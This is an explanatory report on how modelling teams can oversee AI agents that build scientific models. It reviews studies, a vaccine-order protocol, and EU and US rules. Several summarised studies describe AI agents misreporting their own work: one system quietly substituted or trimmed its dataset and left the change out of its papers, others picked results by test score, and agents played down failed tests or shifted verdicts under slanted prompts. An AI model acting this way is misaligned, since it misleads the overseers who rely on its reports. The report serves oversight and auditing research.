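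Zhu and colleagues did not estimate ψA or ψZ, and their experiment did not vary the number of candidates or the attention that people paid, so the failure rates don't confirm the formula. The formula shows what would follow if attention worked as Zhu and colleagues assume. An agency would have to take measurements from its own reviewers before using the formula to plan their week.

### Errors that experts found in agents' models

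A human checkpoint is useful only if the reviewer can recognise the errors that agents make. Brown and colleagues looked for such errors in fisheries models in a 2026 paper in *Fish and Fisheries*, summarised in Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models*. They asked agents to relate the number of fish to coral habitat, fit a curve to fish growth, and carry out a yield-per-recruit analysis, which estimates how much catch a fishery gets from each young fish that joins the population. They gave the agents several pages of instructions for each task and ran each task ten times per AI model.

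The two Claude models in the study, Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, repeatedly applied natural mortality to the youngest age group in the yield analysis, although the instructions told them not to. In a simple version of such a model, with a natural mortality rate of 0.2 a year, this mistake would multiply the starting number of fish by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, making every catch estimate 18% too low. The yield curve would keep its shape and peak at the same level of fishing, so a manager who looked only at the chart would not notice the mistake.

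In the coral task, some of the habitat measurements rose and fell together so closely that a statistical model could not reliably separate their effects. Ecologists routinely check for this, but Brown and colleagues deliberately left the check out of the instructions to see whether the agents would run it anyway. None did, and their models still ran without errors and produced results that looked coherent.

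Results also varied from run to run and with the company hosting the AI model. Kimi K2, an open model that many companies host, did much better when the researchers sent requests only to the best-performing hosts. An agency that tested an agent with one host could therefore get worse results after switching to another, even if the model's name stayed the same.

*Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst*, from the British research foundation Nesta, reports similar problems with newer models. Nesta turned its analysts' past work into tests for AI agents. The agents did very well when the task was clear and they could check whether they had succeeded. Every run combined a set of messy spreadsheets correctly, and every run built a better classification model than Nesta's analysts had.

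The agents did much worse when the way of recording the data had changed partway through the series. When the instructions told them to deal with any changes as appropriate, no run produced a comparable series. About 20% of runs did when the instructions named the year of the change, and all runs did when the instructions specified exactly how the definition had changed. The agents could do the work, but someone who knew the data had to tell them what was needed.

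Nesta also had agents repeat an analysis that, like the Chinese insurance study, compared changes in two groups over time. Nesta's own analysts had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions. The agents did not reach this conclusion in any run, even when their models and estimates were nearly identical to the analysts'. In some runs they mentioned concerns, but in most they described the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive. The agents' choices of model also changed the main estimate by up to 100%.

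HLER's early drafts had played down a failed test in the same way. The agents in these cases often had the relevant evidence but interpreted it too favourably, much as Kosmos was better at analysing data than at interpreting it. A person can guard against this by deciding before the run what a failed test will mean, for instance that a clear difference in earlier trends rules out any causal claim. Software can then stop the study automatically, so nobody has to resist a well-written argument to continue.

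Better AI models may eventually make such precautions unnecessary. Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 are now old, and newer agents may well avoid their mistake about mortality. But when Nesta repeated its Claude Opus 4.6 tests on the newer Claude Fable 5, the results didn't visibly change. Nesta expects better tools and instructions for agents to help more than new models will. Its tests are internal and it doesn't say how many runs they involved, so other researchers can't easily check the percentages.

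### Whether AI helps people find errors

An AI assistant might help people who miss errors because they have too little time. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested this on published social science research in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code or data, and propose two further checks of whether the findings held up.

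Some teams could not use AI, while others could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT had to do the work, and team members were not allowed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves. They could only upload the files, write prompts and run the code that ChatGPT gave them.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
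| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed at least one good further check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing a key variable. Teams with an AI assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without one, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Automation bias might explain the pattern, or the AI-assisted teams may have spent time writing prompts instead of reading code. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. Among the AI-assisted teams, those with more experience of AI seemed to find errors faster, but there were too few teams to be sure.

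The AI-led teams had a person present at every step, but this helped little because she could not see what she was supposed to supervise. An epidemiologist who receives an agent's summary without the underlying model is in much the same position.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o at events held between February and November 2024. Newer AI would probably do much better than the 37% figure, since agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol can now rebuild published tissue models from the papers alone. Brodeur and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what autonomous AI can do. The finding about AI-assisted teams is harder to update, because a better assistant would find more errors itself, but people might check its answers less carefully. Participants became co-authors however well they did, so the experiment doesn't show what reviewers would find if their jobs depended on it.

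### Reviewing the paper or the whole record

Journals already have a human checkpoint, peer review, but it misses many errors in modelling done by people. One well-documented example is data leakage, in which information from the data meant for testing a model gets into its training and makes the model look more accurate than it is. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed the literature and found that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. We can't calculate a rate from this count, because nobody had checked all the other papers in those fields, but it shows that a reviewer's approval is a weak guarantee against leakage. *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science* (2025), a comment in Nature, warns that without clear protocols for catching errors, AI's growing role in science could do more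 harm than good.

Reviewers of AI-generated work may also find that the most important choices do not appear in the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. To check for bad scientific practice, they invented a classification task that the systems could not have seen in training.

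To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues mislabelled some of the data so that no method should score much above 80% in some runs, or 70% in others, without seeing the test answers. Neither system used the test answers during training. But in one run with a 70% ceiling, Agent Laboratory reported 71%, and its code used only part of the dataset. In another run it made up its own dataset, and the reason it gave in its log was to work faster. It did not mention the change in either paper.

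Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which of their experiments to report. They took five experiments and swapped their test scores, so that the one that had done best in training and validation appeared to do worst on the test. Both systems tended to prefer experiments with high test scores, even when the other evidence for them was weak. This defeats the purpose of a test set, which is to check a method after the researcher has chosen it.

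The same thing could happen in scientific modelling if an agent tried many model structures and reported the one that passed. Suppose each of 20 worthless models has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A reviewer who sees only the successful model will think the chance of a lucky pass was 5%. She needs to know about the other 19, which are recorded only in the agent's log.

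Luo and colleagues then tested how much the logs and code help by having a language model judge whether each piece of research contained one of these problems. Its accuracy was 51% with only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% with the paper, logs and code. The logs helped most with choices made along the way, such as which results to report, and the code helped most when the program did not do what the paper described.

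The auditor was an AI system, so these percentages may not apply to human reviewers. A person might notice something suspicious in a paper that the auditor missed, but would find it much harder to read thousands of lines of log. The systems and the auditor date from 2025, and one of the systems wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model. A newer auditor would probably do better with the same material, but no auditor can find a discarded experiment in a paper that doesn't mention it.

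### Which checkpoints the evidence supports

Fixed code has the best experimental support. It does the same thing on every run, and people don't need to watch it once they have chosen and tested it. Similar automatic checks could catch some of the errors that Brown and colleagues found. For example, one line of code could confirm that a fisheries model starts with the full number of young fish. But somebody has to think of the check, and code can't decide what question a model should answer or what a ministry should do with the result.

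The evidence favours human gates where a person knows something the agent doesn't and can use it before the results are in. Nesta's analysts knew that the definition of their data had changed, and the agents went from complete failure to complete success once the analysts told them. The equivalent in epidemic modelling would be for an epidemiologist to set the range of infectious periods before the agent starts calibration. HLER's fixed code could test for parallel trends, but no automatic test would warn the epidemiologist that the agent had chosen badly, because early case counts fit a 5-day infectious period as well as a 10-day one.

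A gate before publication also seems worth keeping, provided the reviewer can refuse publication and has the logs, the code and the results of any failed tests. The publication gate stopped the Chinese insurance study after the AI reviewers had been slow to object. There is much weaker support for relying on a reviewer who signs off after seeing only the finished report, since the AI auditor did no better than chance when it had only the papers.

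None of these studies measured how well gatekeepers do when they have dozens of models to review, so the case for gates is strongest when a few important decisions reach people who have time for them. Further experiments could test this without much spending on AI. Zhu and colleagues had 20 runs with gates and 20 without, but would have needed about 140 of each to reliably detect a fall in failures from 35% to 20%. At their top figure of $1.50 a run, the AI would cost about $420. The gatekeepers' time would cost far more. The gatekeepers should come from outside the research team and handle a realistic workload, and the researchers would also have to count the good studies that the gatekeepers rejected.

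## How modelling teams can keep control at each stage

A team that wants human gates has to decide who is responsible for each one and what happens when that person says no. Currently, scientists mostly check AI output case by case. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output, for example by checking or revising it, after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for more expertise. That is sensible, but a minister still can't tell from it whether anyone checked the assumption her vaccine order depends on.

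Ai2, a research institute that builds AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* about what they would need before trusting agents with their own studies. A correct answer was not enough for them; they also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for and which files it had opened. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), the interviews were exploratory, and the scientists, who all worked in the United States, disagreed about which tasks to hand over.

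The table turns these wishes, and the conditions for effective oversight, into a routine for modelling.

| Stage | Who decides | What they must see | What they do before seeing the AI's answer | What counts as a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The people who will use the model, with a modeller | The decision the model will inform | Write the question, the measure of success and the rule for turning results into advice | The agent does not start |
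| Assumptions and structure | An expert on the subject | Every assumption and its source, including software defaults | Write down acceptable ranges and at least one rival structure | The agent must replace an assumption or run both versions |
| Code and calibration | A modeller | The code, software versions and log, including discarded runs | Predict the result | The team discards the run |
| Validation | Someone who did not build the model | Results of tests the agent has not seen | Choose the tests and the pass marks | The model goes back for revision, and the team writes new tests |
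| Interpretation | The subject expert | Results without the agent's commentary | Write a conclusion | The agent's conclusion stays out of the report |
| Use | The people who will act on the model | The conclusion, and what would change it | Hear a modeller defend the model without AI help | Nobody acts on the model |

Reviewers need the power to stop the work by refusing approval, and a form to fill in is no substitute. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which describes an AI system for long research projects, warns that "a gate that asks for a form produces the form". It also reports an automatic check that stopped any run with fewer than five citations. An agent could pass by scattering five references through its text, while a focused paper with three good ones would fail.

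### A rule for the verdict

Modelling teams can easily write down a model's question but forget to say which results would lead to which advice. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) show how much can go wrong when teams leave this out. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the data that 73 human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent ran the whole study 20 times.

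With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs. When the prompt told it to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, it found support in 18. Its estimates hardly changed. The share that were negative and statistically significant rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Codex found support in 3 runs with the neutral prompt and 5 with the slanted one.

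Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to plans that had no rule for reaching a verdict. Under the slanted prompt, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule. Eighteen of the 20 runs found support, including at least 10 of the 12 without a rule and at least six of the eight with one. A rule that the agent writes therefore seems to offer little protection. A person should write the rule before the run, and ordinary code should apply it wherever possible.

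A ministry that has already announced its plan might well ask an agent to show that vaccine for a third of the population is enough, though few modellers would slant a prompt so openly.

### Listing what the agent filled in

Any description of a model leaves gaps that the agent has to fill. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) studied this with JutulGPT, an agent that builds models of fluids flowing through underground rock. JutulGPT writes and runs code for a simulator, then uses the error messages to correct the code. When a request leaves something open, the agent either asks the user or makes a choice and logs it.

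In the most complex example, a user described an oil reservoir in a few sentences and told the agent to ask about important decisions and state all its assumptions. Before writing any code, the agent asked about the rock's porosity, the fluids, the starting conditions and the wells, and proposed values with reasons. The user overruled its proposal of uniform porosity. The finished model ran without errors and injected exactly the amount of water the user had requested.

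The log still omitted an important assumption. The simulator treats fluids as compressible by default, and the agent never considered compressibility, so it had nothing to log. A second agent rebuilt the model from a technical report on it and assumed the fluids were incompressible. Both models ran and looked plausible, but the water and oil formed a mixed pattern in the original, while the water sank and ran along the bottom layer in the rebuilt model.

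Lie and colleagues say the agent would need a checklist of everything the simulator decides by default, and would have to log each default or ask the user to confirm it. They have not yet built this.

The SIR epidemic model contains a default of the same kind. Its equations imply that the infectious period varies widely between people, so with an average of 5 days, some people recover within hours and others take weeks. If everyone instead stayed equally infectious for exactly T days, the reproduction number would be

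R0 = rT / (1 − e^(−rT))

For growth of 0.1 a day and T = 5 days, this gives a reproduction number of 1.27 instead of 1.5. The share of people who need to be immunised falls from 33% to 21%, a difference of about seven million people in a country the size of Italy. An agent's log could include an excellent source for "5 days" but no record of the variation.

A useful list therefore gives the source of each assumption, which may be the user's request, a published study, the data, the agent's own choice or a software default. It also shows how much the recommendation changes when the agent varies each assumption over a plausible range, so the reviewer can start with the assumptions that matter most. Asking for a plan before any code runs also helps. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), scientists found an agent's work easier to review when they could see its plan.

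Teams can also use the language model to prompt their experts with questions. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Large Language Models*, Corzo, Varouchakis and colleagues (2026) use one to guide environmental modellers through checklists and log their decisions, while the experts make every final choice. They tried this on groundwater in Greece and report that modelling decisions became more transparent and reproducible, though their evidence comes from case studies with no comparison group. *Report of the 2026 Workshop on Next-Generation Ecosystems for Scientific Computing* (2026) calls for records of decisions and assumptions throughout scientific computing.

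### Running the agent many times

Repeating a run is an easy way to find gaps in a request. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents (100 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Claude Opus 4.6) analyse the same ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the American stock market. When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5% a year. Both answers could be correct because the fund's price had roughly doubled. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates.

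The median run cost $3.17 and took 53 minutes, so a team could spend less than the cost of an hour of an expert's time to learn that its question was ambiguous. When Gao and Xiao asked about a precisely defined quantity, the gap between buying and selling prices, all 150 agents found a decline of similar size.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a trend line. None used ratios between successive periods, as 58% of the 164 human teams in an earlier study had. That comparison is loose, because the data and most of the questions differed, and the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged trend lines. The agents also shared an omission. Two of the six questions depended on classifying each trade as started by a buyer or a seller, and no agent checked how accurate its classification was.

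If an agent makes a particular choice in one run out of ten, 20 runs have an 88% chance of including it at least once. But repeated runs can't reveal a choice the agent never makes. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports an example: no language model in the study proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect, without being asked.

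Adding a second AI model helps somewhat. When agents were asked whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one type of measure and all the Opus agents chose another. But even models from different companies can make similar choices. In the immigration study, the analyses by Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams' analyses. So a person should also list some alternatives before looking at what the agents did.

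The team should keep the runs separate until it has compared them, because agreement between agents that have read each other's work confirms very little. When Gao and Xiao gave each agent written criticism from AI reviewers, 42% of the agents renamed at least one measure, but the spread of answers barely changed. They then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports. Answers to some questions converged sharply, but largely through imitation. On trading volume, where the five reports disagreed, 91% of the agents switched measures, many of them in opposite directions.

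### Predictions and hidden tests

Engelhardt has his physics students write down the size and direction they expect a result to have before they hand the problem to an agent. A modeller who does this can compare the result with her prediction. If they differ, she has to find out whether she or the model was wrong, instead of inventing a reason why the result makes sense. The evidence for this practice is indirect. Experiments show that people drift towards an answer they have already seen, but that doesn't prove that writing down a prediction first protects them.

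Predictions also leave a record that a team can score. Someone guessing whether a result will rise or fall has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right out of 20. A modeller who manages it probably understands something about how her models behave.

Engelhardt lists simple tests for simulations, most of which take minutes. Modellers can check the units, try a case with a known answer, halve the time step, or confirm that quantities such as energy stay constant. In an epidemic model, the number of people should stay constant if nobody is born or dies, and an outbreak should fade if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Engelhardt's rule is that modellers must never rely solely on the system being checked to determine whether it passed.

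People should choose the tests and hide some of them from the agent, because an agent that can see a test can revise the model until it passes. Each time the team tells the agent which hidden test it failed, the agent learns something about that test, so the team should save a few for the final version. For data collected over time or across a region, Corzo and colleagues recommend holding back whole blocks instead of random points. Tuesday's case count, for example, is so close to Monday's and Wednesday's that a model can predict it from them without having learned anything useful.

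### A separate re-run

Rerunning the final code on another computer shows whether it produced the reported numbers. Rebuilding the model from its written description is a harder test, which shows whether the description is complete.

Lie and colleagues tried this with three descriptions of their reservoir. An agent given the most detailed one reproduced the shape of the reservoir and the wells, but not the exact pattern of the rock, because it used the same random seed as the original but drew the random numbers in a different order. Another agent, given a description the length of a journal summary, moved some of the wells and changed the reservoir's shape, which changed the amount of fluid inside. All three rebuilt models ran without errors, so a team that checked only for errors would have accepted them all.

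Alizadeh and colleagues found the same limit in statistical work. They asked two agents to reproduce 72 published estimates, and both matched all of them when they had the original code. Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% exactly. Both agents still usually got the direction and statistical significance right if they knew which model the paper had used. Teams should therefore archive the code, settings and software versions, and treat any difference between a rebuilt model and the original as a sign that the description omits something.

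People leave out such details too. In a benchmark on storing carbon dioxide underground, 18 teams worked from an unusually detailed description. Lie and colleagues report that the teams' unreported choices affected the results at least as much as the computational choices they documented.

AI agents can do much of this checking. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents reliably checked each other's studies when they ran the code. But the checking agent must not have access to the first agent's files. Gao and Xiao noticed that agents could look at each other's output in trial runs without this isolation.

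### Interpreting and defending the model

Before reading the agent's conclusion, the expert should look at the results and write down what she thinks they show. Agents have tended to interpret failed tests too favourably, and she is more likely to notice this if she has already reached her own view. She may also know things that aren't in the data. When Ai2 worked with medical researchers at Providence, its AI system proposed some hypotheses that were statistically striking but medically implausible. The system became much more useful once the researchers contributed what they knew. If her conclusion differs from the agent's, she should look for a test that would show which is right, since the mistake could be hers.

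Somebody then has to defend the model without AI help. Engelhardt has his students take coding quizzes without AI and then orally defend work they did with it. He removes the comments from their code beforehand, so they have to explain it themselves. At a health agency, two colleagues could pick an assumption and ask the modeller where it enters the code, how the result would change without it and what evidence would make her withdraw the model. According to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, scientists must answer questions about the work they do with agents, and a defence shows in advance whether they can.

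If the modeller can't answer, the team should delay publication until she can, or find someone else who can. Engelhardt designed his method for small classes, and he notes that his field has no controlled studies yet of students who learn this way. The method's value for professional modellers is also untested.

### Overseeing many models at once

A laboratory that produces hundreds of models cannot be ready to defend each one. Pal and Mueller (2026) designed a set of linked charts, AI Scientist Mission Control, that helps people overseeing large collections of AI-generated research decide what to examine. They tried it on 103 papers by FARS, an automated system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours.

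An AI reviewer had already scored the papers, but about three-quarters of the scores fell in the same "acceptable" band, so they did little to show which papers needed attention. Mission Control adds maps of how topics and novelty changed over time, and a network of weaknesses that often occur together. Papers with low scores were more likely to have poor comparisons with other methods and too little statistical validation and testing of how the results depended on the assumptions. A supervisor who sees the same weakness in 40 papers can change the agent's instructions once instead of correcting every paper.

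However, the AI reviewer's scores partly determine what people look at, and Pal and Mueller warn that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review. Evans asked thousands of scientists to judge ideas that AI had generated from their own papers, and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A laboratory should therefore use the scores to find patterns, but fully review some models chosen at random and others that important decisions depend on.

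### Planting faults to test the reviewers

A modelling team can plant faults to find out how many its reviewers miss, which it can't tell just from the number they find. Engelhardt uses planted faults to teach physics. He gives students a simulation that is subtly wrong, perhaps because a force has the wrong sign or the time step is ten times too long, and grades them on the diagnosis. He does this to give them practice, but a modelling team could use the same exercise to measure how well its reviewers find faults.

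Someone outside the review team would take sound models, insert mistakes that agents are known to make and mix the altered models in with the normal work. Reviewers would know that this happens but not when. That person would keep a register of the altered models so that none is used, and would tell reviewers afterwards which mistakes were planted so that they don't blame the agent. The batch also needs sound models, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

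Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted faults. Her detection rate is 70%, but with so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If a fifth of the agent's models are faulty and she misses 30% of those, then

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

so about 6% of all models are faulty and pass. Across the confidence interval, the figure ranges from about 2% to 11%. The share among approved models is slightly higher, because she has removed other models from the total. If she never rejects a sound model, she approves 86 out of every 100, and 6 of those 86, or 7%, are faulty.

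Narrowing the interval to roughly ten percentage points on either side would take about 80 planted faults. A small team could reach that number by pooling its reviewers' results, but the average could hide one reviewer who misses nearly everything. The test also can't detect modest changes quickly. If the same reviewer caught 10 of 20 faults six months later, the drop could easily be due to chance.

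The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of the real faults that remain. If the reviewer found seven real faults in the same batch, and real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about ten, so about three remain. But people can only plant mistakes they have thought of. Real faults are likely to include stranger ones, so the calculation probably overstates the share of real faults the reviewer finds.

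### Keeping skills alive

Reviewers need to build models themselves occasionally, or they may lose the ability to find faults. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Ai2's study, as reported by EconoTimes, suggests that automating a familiar procedure can save experienced scientists time, while trainees may benefit from doing it themselves.

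Engelhardt has his students build a method by hand before they delegate it. They write a 15-line program that moves a simulation forward in small steps, watch it fail when the steps are too large, and write it again without AI in a quiz. They use ready-made routines only after that, and agents later still. An epidemiologist could do something similar by coding the SIR model from memory and adding a latent period. Half a day of this each month would take about 2% to 3% of her working time.

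The calculator is the best precedent. Engelhardt cites three decades of research reviews which found that calculators did no harm, and often helped, when teachers deliberately kept up pupils' number sense. But nobody knows how much practice is enough for modelling. Engelhardt's framework assumes that a short period of working by hand is enough, and he calls this its central untested assumption. There is even less evidence for professionals, who need to keep a skill they already have.

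The case for having people take turns building and reviewing models rests mostly on common sense. Rotation gives everyone practice at both jobs and stops one person from approving the same agent's work for months, although a reviewer may move on just as she has learned how the agent tends to work. The Hastings Center reports a proposal for AI-validation specialists, who would get to know an agent well but could lose the skill their work depends on if they never built models. A team could use planted faults to test whether unaided practice or rotation improves detection.

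### The vaccine order, step by step

Suppose the disease is severe and the ministry has to decide how much vaccine to order. The hours below are illustrative and count only people's time.

1. A ministry official and an epidemiologist write the purpose. They agree that one infection is as bad as five needless immunisations, so the ministry will order for half the population if the chance of a 10-day infectious period is above 10%, and for a third otherwise. (2 hours)
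2. The epidemiologist writes "5 to 10 days" before opening the agent's list of assumptions. The list says the agent took 5 days from a textbook. She refuses to accept the single value and requires runs at both ends of the range. From patient data, she puts the chance of a 10-day period at 30%. (2 hours)
3. She predicts that the share to immunise will be about 33% at one end and 50% at the other. The agent then writes the code and calibrates the model. (30 minutes)
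4. A colleague runs hidden tests. When each case infects two others, immunising just over half the population should stop the growth. The model should also predict three weeks of case counts that the agent has not seen. (2 hours)
5. Another colleague reruns the code and has an agent from a different company rebuild the model from its description. If the shares differ by more than one percentage point, the team looks for a missing assumption. (2 hours)
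6. The epidemiologist reads the results without the agent's commentary and writes her conclusion. Only then does she read the agent's advice. (1 hour)
7. She defends the model to two colleagues for 40 minutes. The ministry then applies its rule and orders vaccine for half the population. (2 hours)

The team can't tell from the case counts in step 4 whether the infectious period is 5 days or 10, because both fit early data. The team deals with that uncertainty in steps 1 and 2, so it should cut other steps first if time is short.

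### What to delegate and what the safeguards cost

The protocol takes about eleven and a half hours of people's time, while the agent in the Italian vaccination study finished in under ten minutes. AI may free up much of that time in other work. In a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, more than 600 scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. At that rate, one modeller would save as much time as the protocol takes in less than two weeks. But these are the scientists' own estimates, and they said they put most of the saved time into more research. A manager who wants that time to go to checking will have to plan for it.

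No team could apply the full protocol to every model. A laboratory producing 93 models a week would need about 27 people working on it full-time. It makes more sense to match the amount of checking to the stage of the work and to what depends on the model.

Lotz and Wenzel conclude in *Research with AI Agents* (2026) that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion set in advance. By that standard, writing code for a tested simulator, running a calibration, varying assumptions, rerunning a finished model and drawing charts are all low-risk tasks to delegate. Searching for published parameter values is riskier, because the answer won't show that a study is missing. People are needed most for the purpose, the assumptions that could change the decision, the choice of tests and the final interpretation, which also take up most of the hours in the protocol.

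In an emergency, a team could do only steps 1, 2 and 6, which take five hours, before the order goes out, and do the rest afterwards. It should tell the ministry which checks it has postponed, and the ministry should avoid committing to the whole order until the team has finished them.

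## What laws, regulators, funders and journals require

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for human oversight, but only for certain uses, which exclude most scientific modelling. A team in the EU that skipped every step of the vaccine protocol would probably not break it. Banks, drug companies and British civil servants work under rules written for models, and some of those rules are closer to what a modelling team needs.

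### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act deals with high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that an overseer can

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produces; and
- intervene or stop it.

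Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, the two articles require much more than a signature. They cover the overseer's power and knowledge, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. They do less to ensure self-control, because people who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with 26 minutes per model lacks the necessary support, but neither article sets a minimum review time.

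For most high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. They can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

No developer has to comply with Article 14 yet. Most high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), rules for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and kept the Act's core requirements, according to the law firm Steptoe's note *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

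The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The Act presumes that a developer who follows an official EU standard complies with the matching requirement, so these standards will largely determine what oversight means in practice. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the European Parliament lists the others as in development.

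Even after 2027, the Act will probably not apply to the vaccine model. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. A ministry that used AI to decide which patients qualify for a vaccine could be covered, but one that used it to work out how many doses to buy probably would not be, although a mistake could affect ten million people.

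The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A laboratory's own epidemic-modelling agent would qualify while the laboratory used it only for research, but it would lose the exemption if a ministry began using it to plan vaccinations. A general-purpose agent would not qualify, because its developer sells it for many other purposes. Even without the exemption, Article 14 would apply only if the use counted as high-risk.

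### Effective challenge in American banking

Banks use models to estimate losses and set prices, and American regulators have published guidance on the risks since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced the 2011 text but kept its central idea of "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

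A health agency could adopt this definition almost word for word. It excludes a reviewer who first sees the vaccine model the day before the press conference, because she can no longer influence it, and a reviewer who built the model, because she isn't independent. The 2011 text also said that effective challenge depends partly on incentives, and suggested that pay could strengthen them. The new definition omits incentives, though the guidance elsewhere warns about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them.

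The more material a model is, the more rigorous the oversight it needs. Materiality combines the model's exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is a matter of judgment, and a model that helps to meet legal requirements usually counts as riskier. A bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

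By this standard, the simple three-equation SIR model would need thorough scrutiny if a ministry used it to order vaccine, while a much more complicated model of the same disease might need little if a student built it for practice. If the ministry later wanted to use the student's model, the guidance would suggest further analysis first, because using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk. The AI Act's research exemption has no such step for a model's results, which policymakers can take from a journal article without anyone putting an AI system into service.

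Other parts of the guidance also suit AI-assisted modelling. Banks should consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods, a risk that also arises when several health agencies use the same AI agent. They should also test models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before anyone has validated it, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

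However, the guidance covers traditional statistical models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". If an agent wrote an ordinary credit model, the guidance would therefore seem to cover the finished model but not the agent that chose its assumptions. Reviewers could challenge the assumptions they saw, but would have no guidance on how to test how the agent tends to behave or what to require in its log. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that banks have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, a consultancy's note from July 2026, says the regulators were planning to ask the industry for information on the subject.

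The guidance also has little legal force, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

### Drug regulators and the UK's Aqua Book

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the model's risk by how much the answer depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company needs stronger evidence for higher-risk models.

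The draft gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home and which must stay under observation. The risk is high because a wrong answer could kill someone and nothing else would catch it. In the other, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount would also be serious, but the factory separately tests a sample of vials before release, so the model's risk is moderate.

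The vaccine model would rate as high-risk on both counts if the ministry relied on it alone. A direct study of how long patients stay infectious would lower the risk, even if the model stayed the same, because the order would depend less on the agent's choice.

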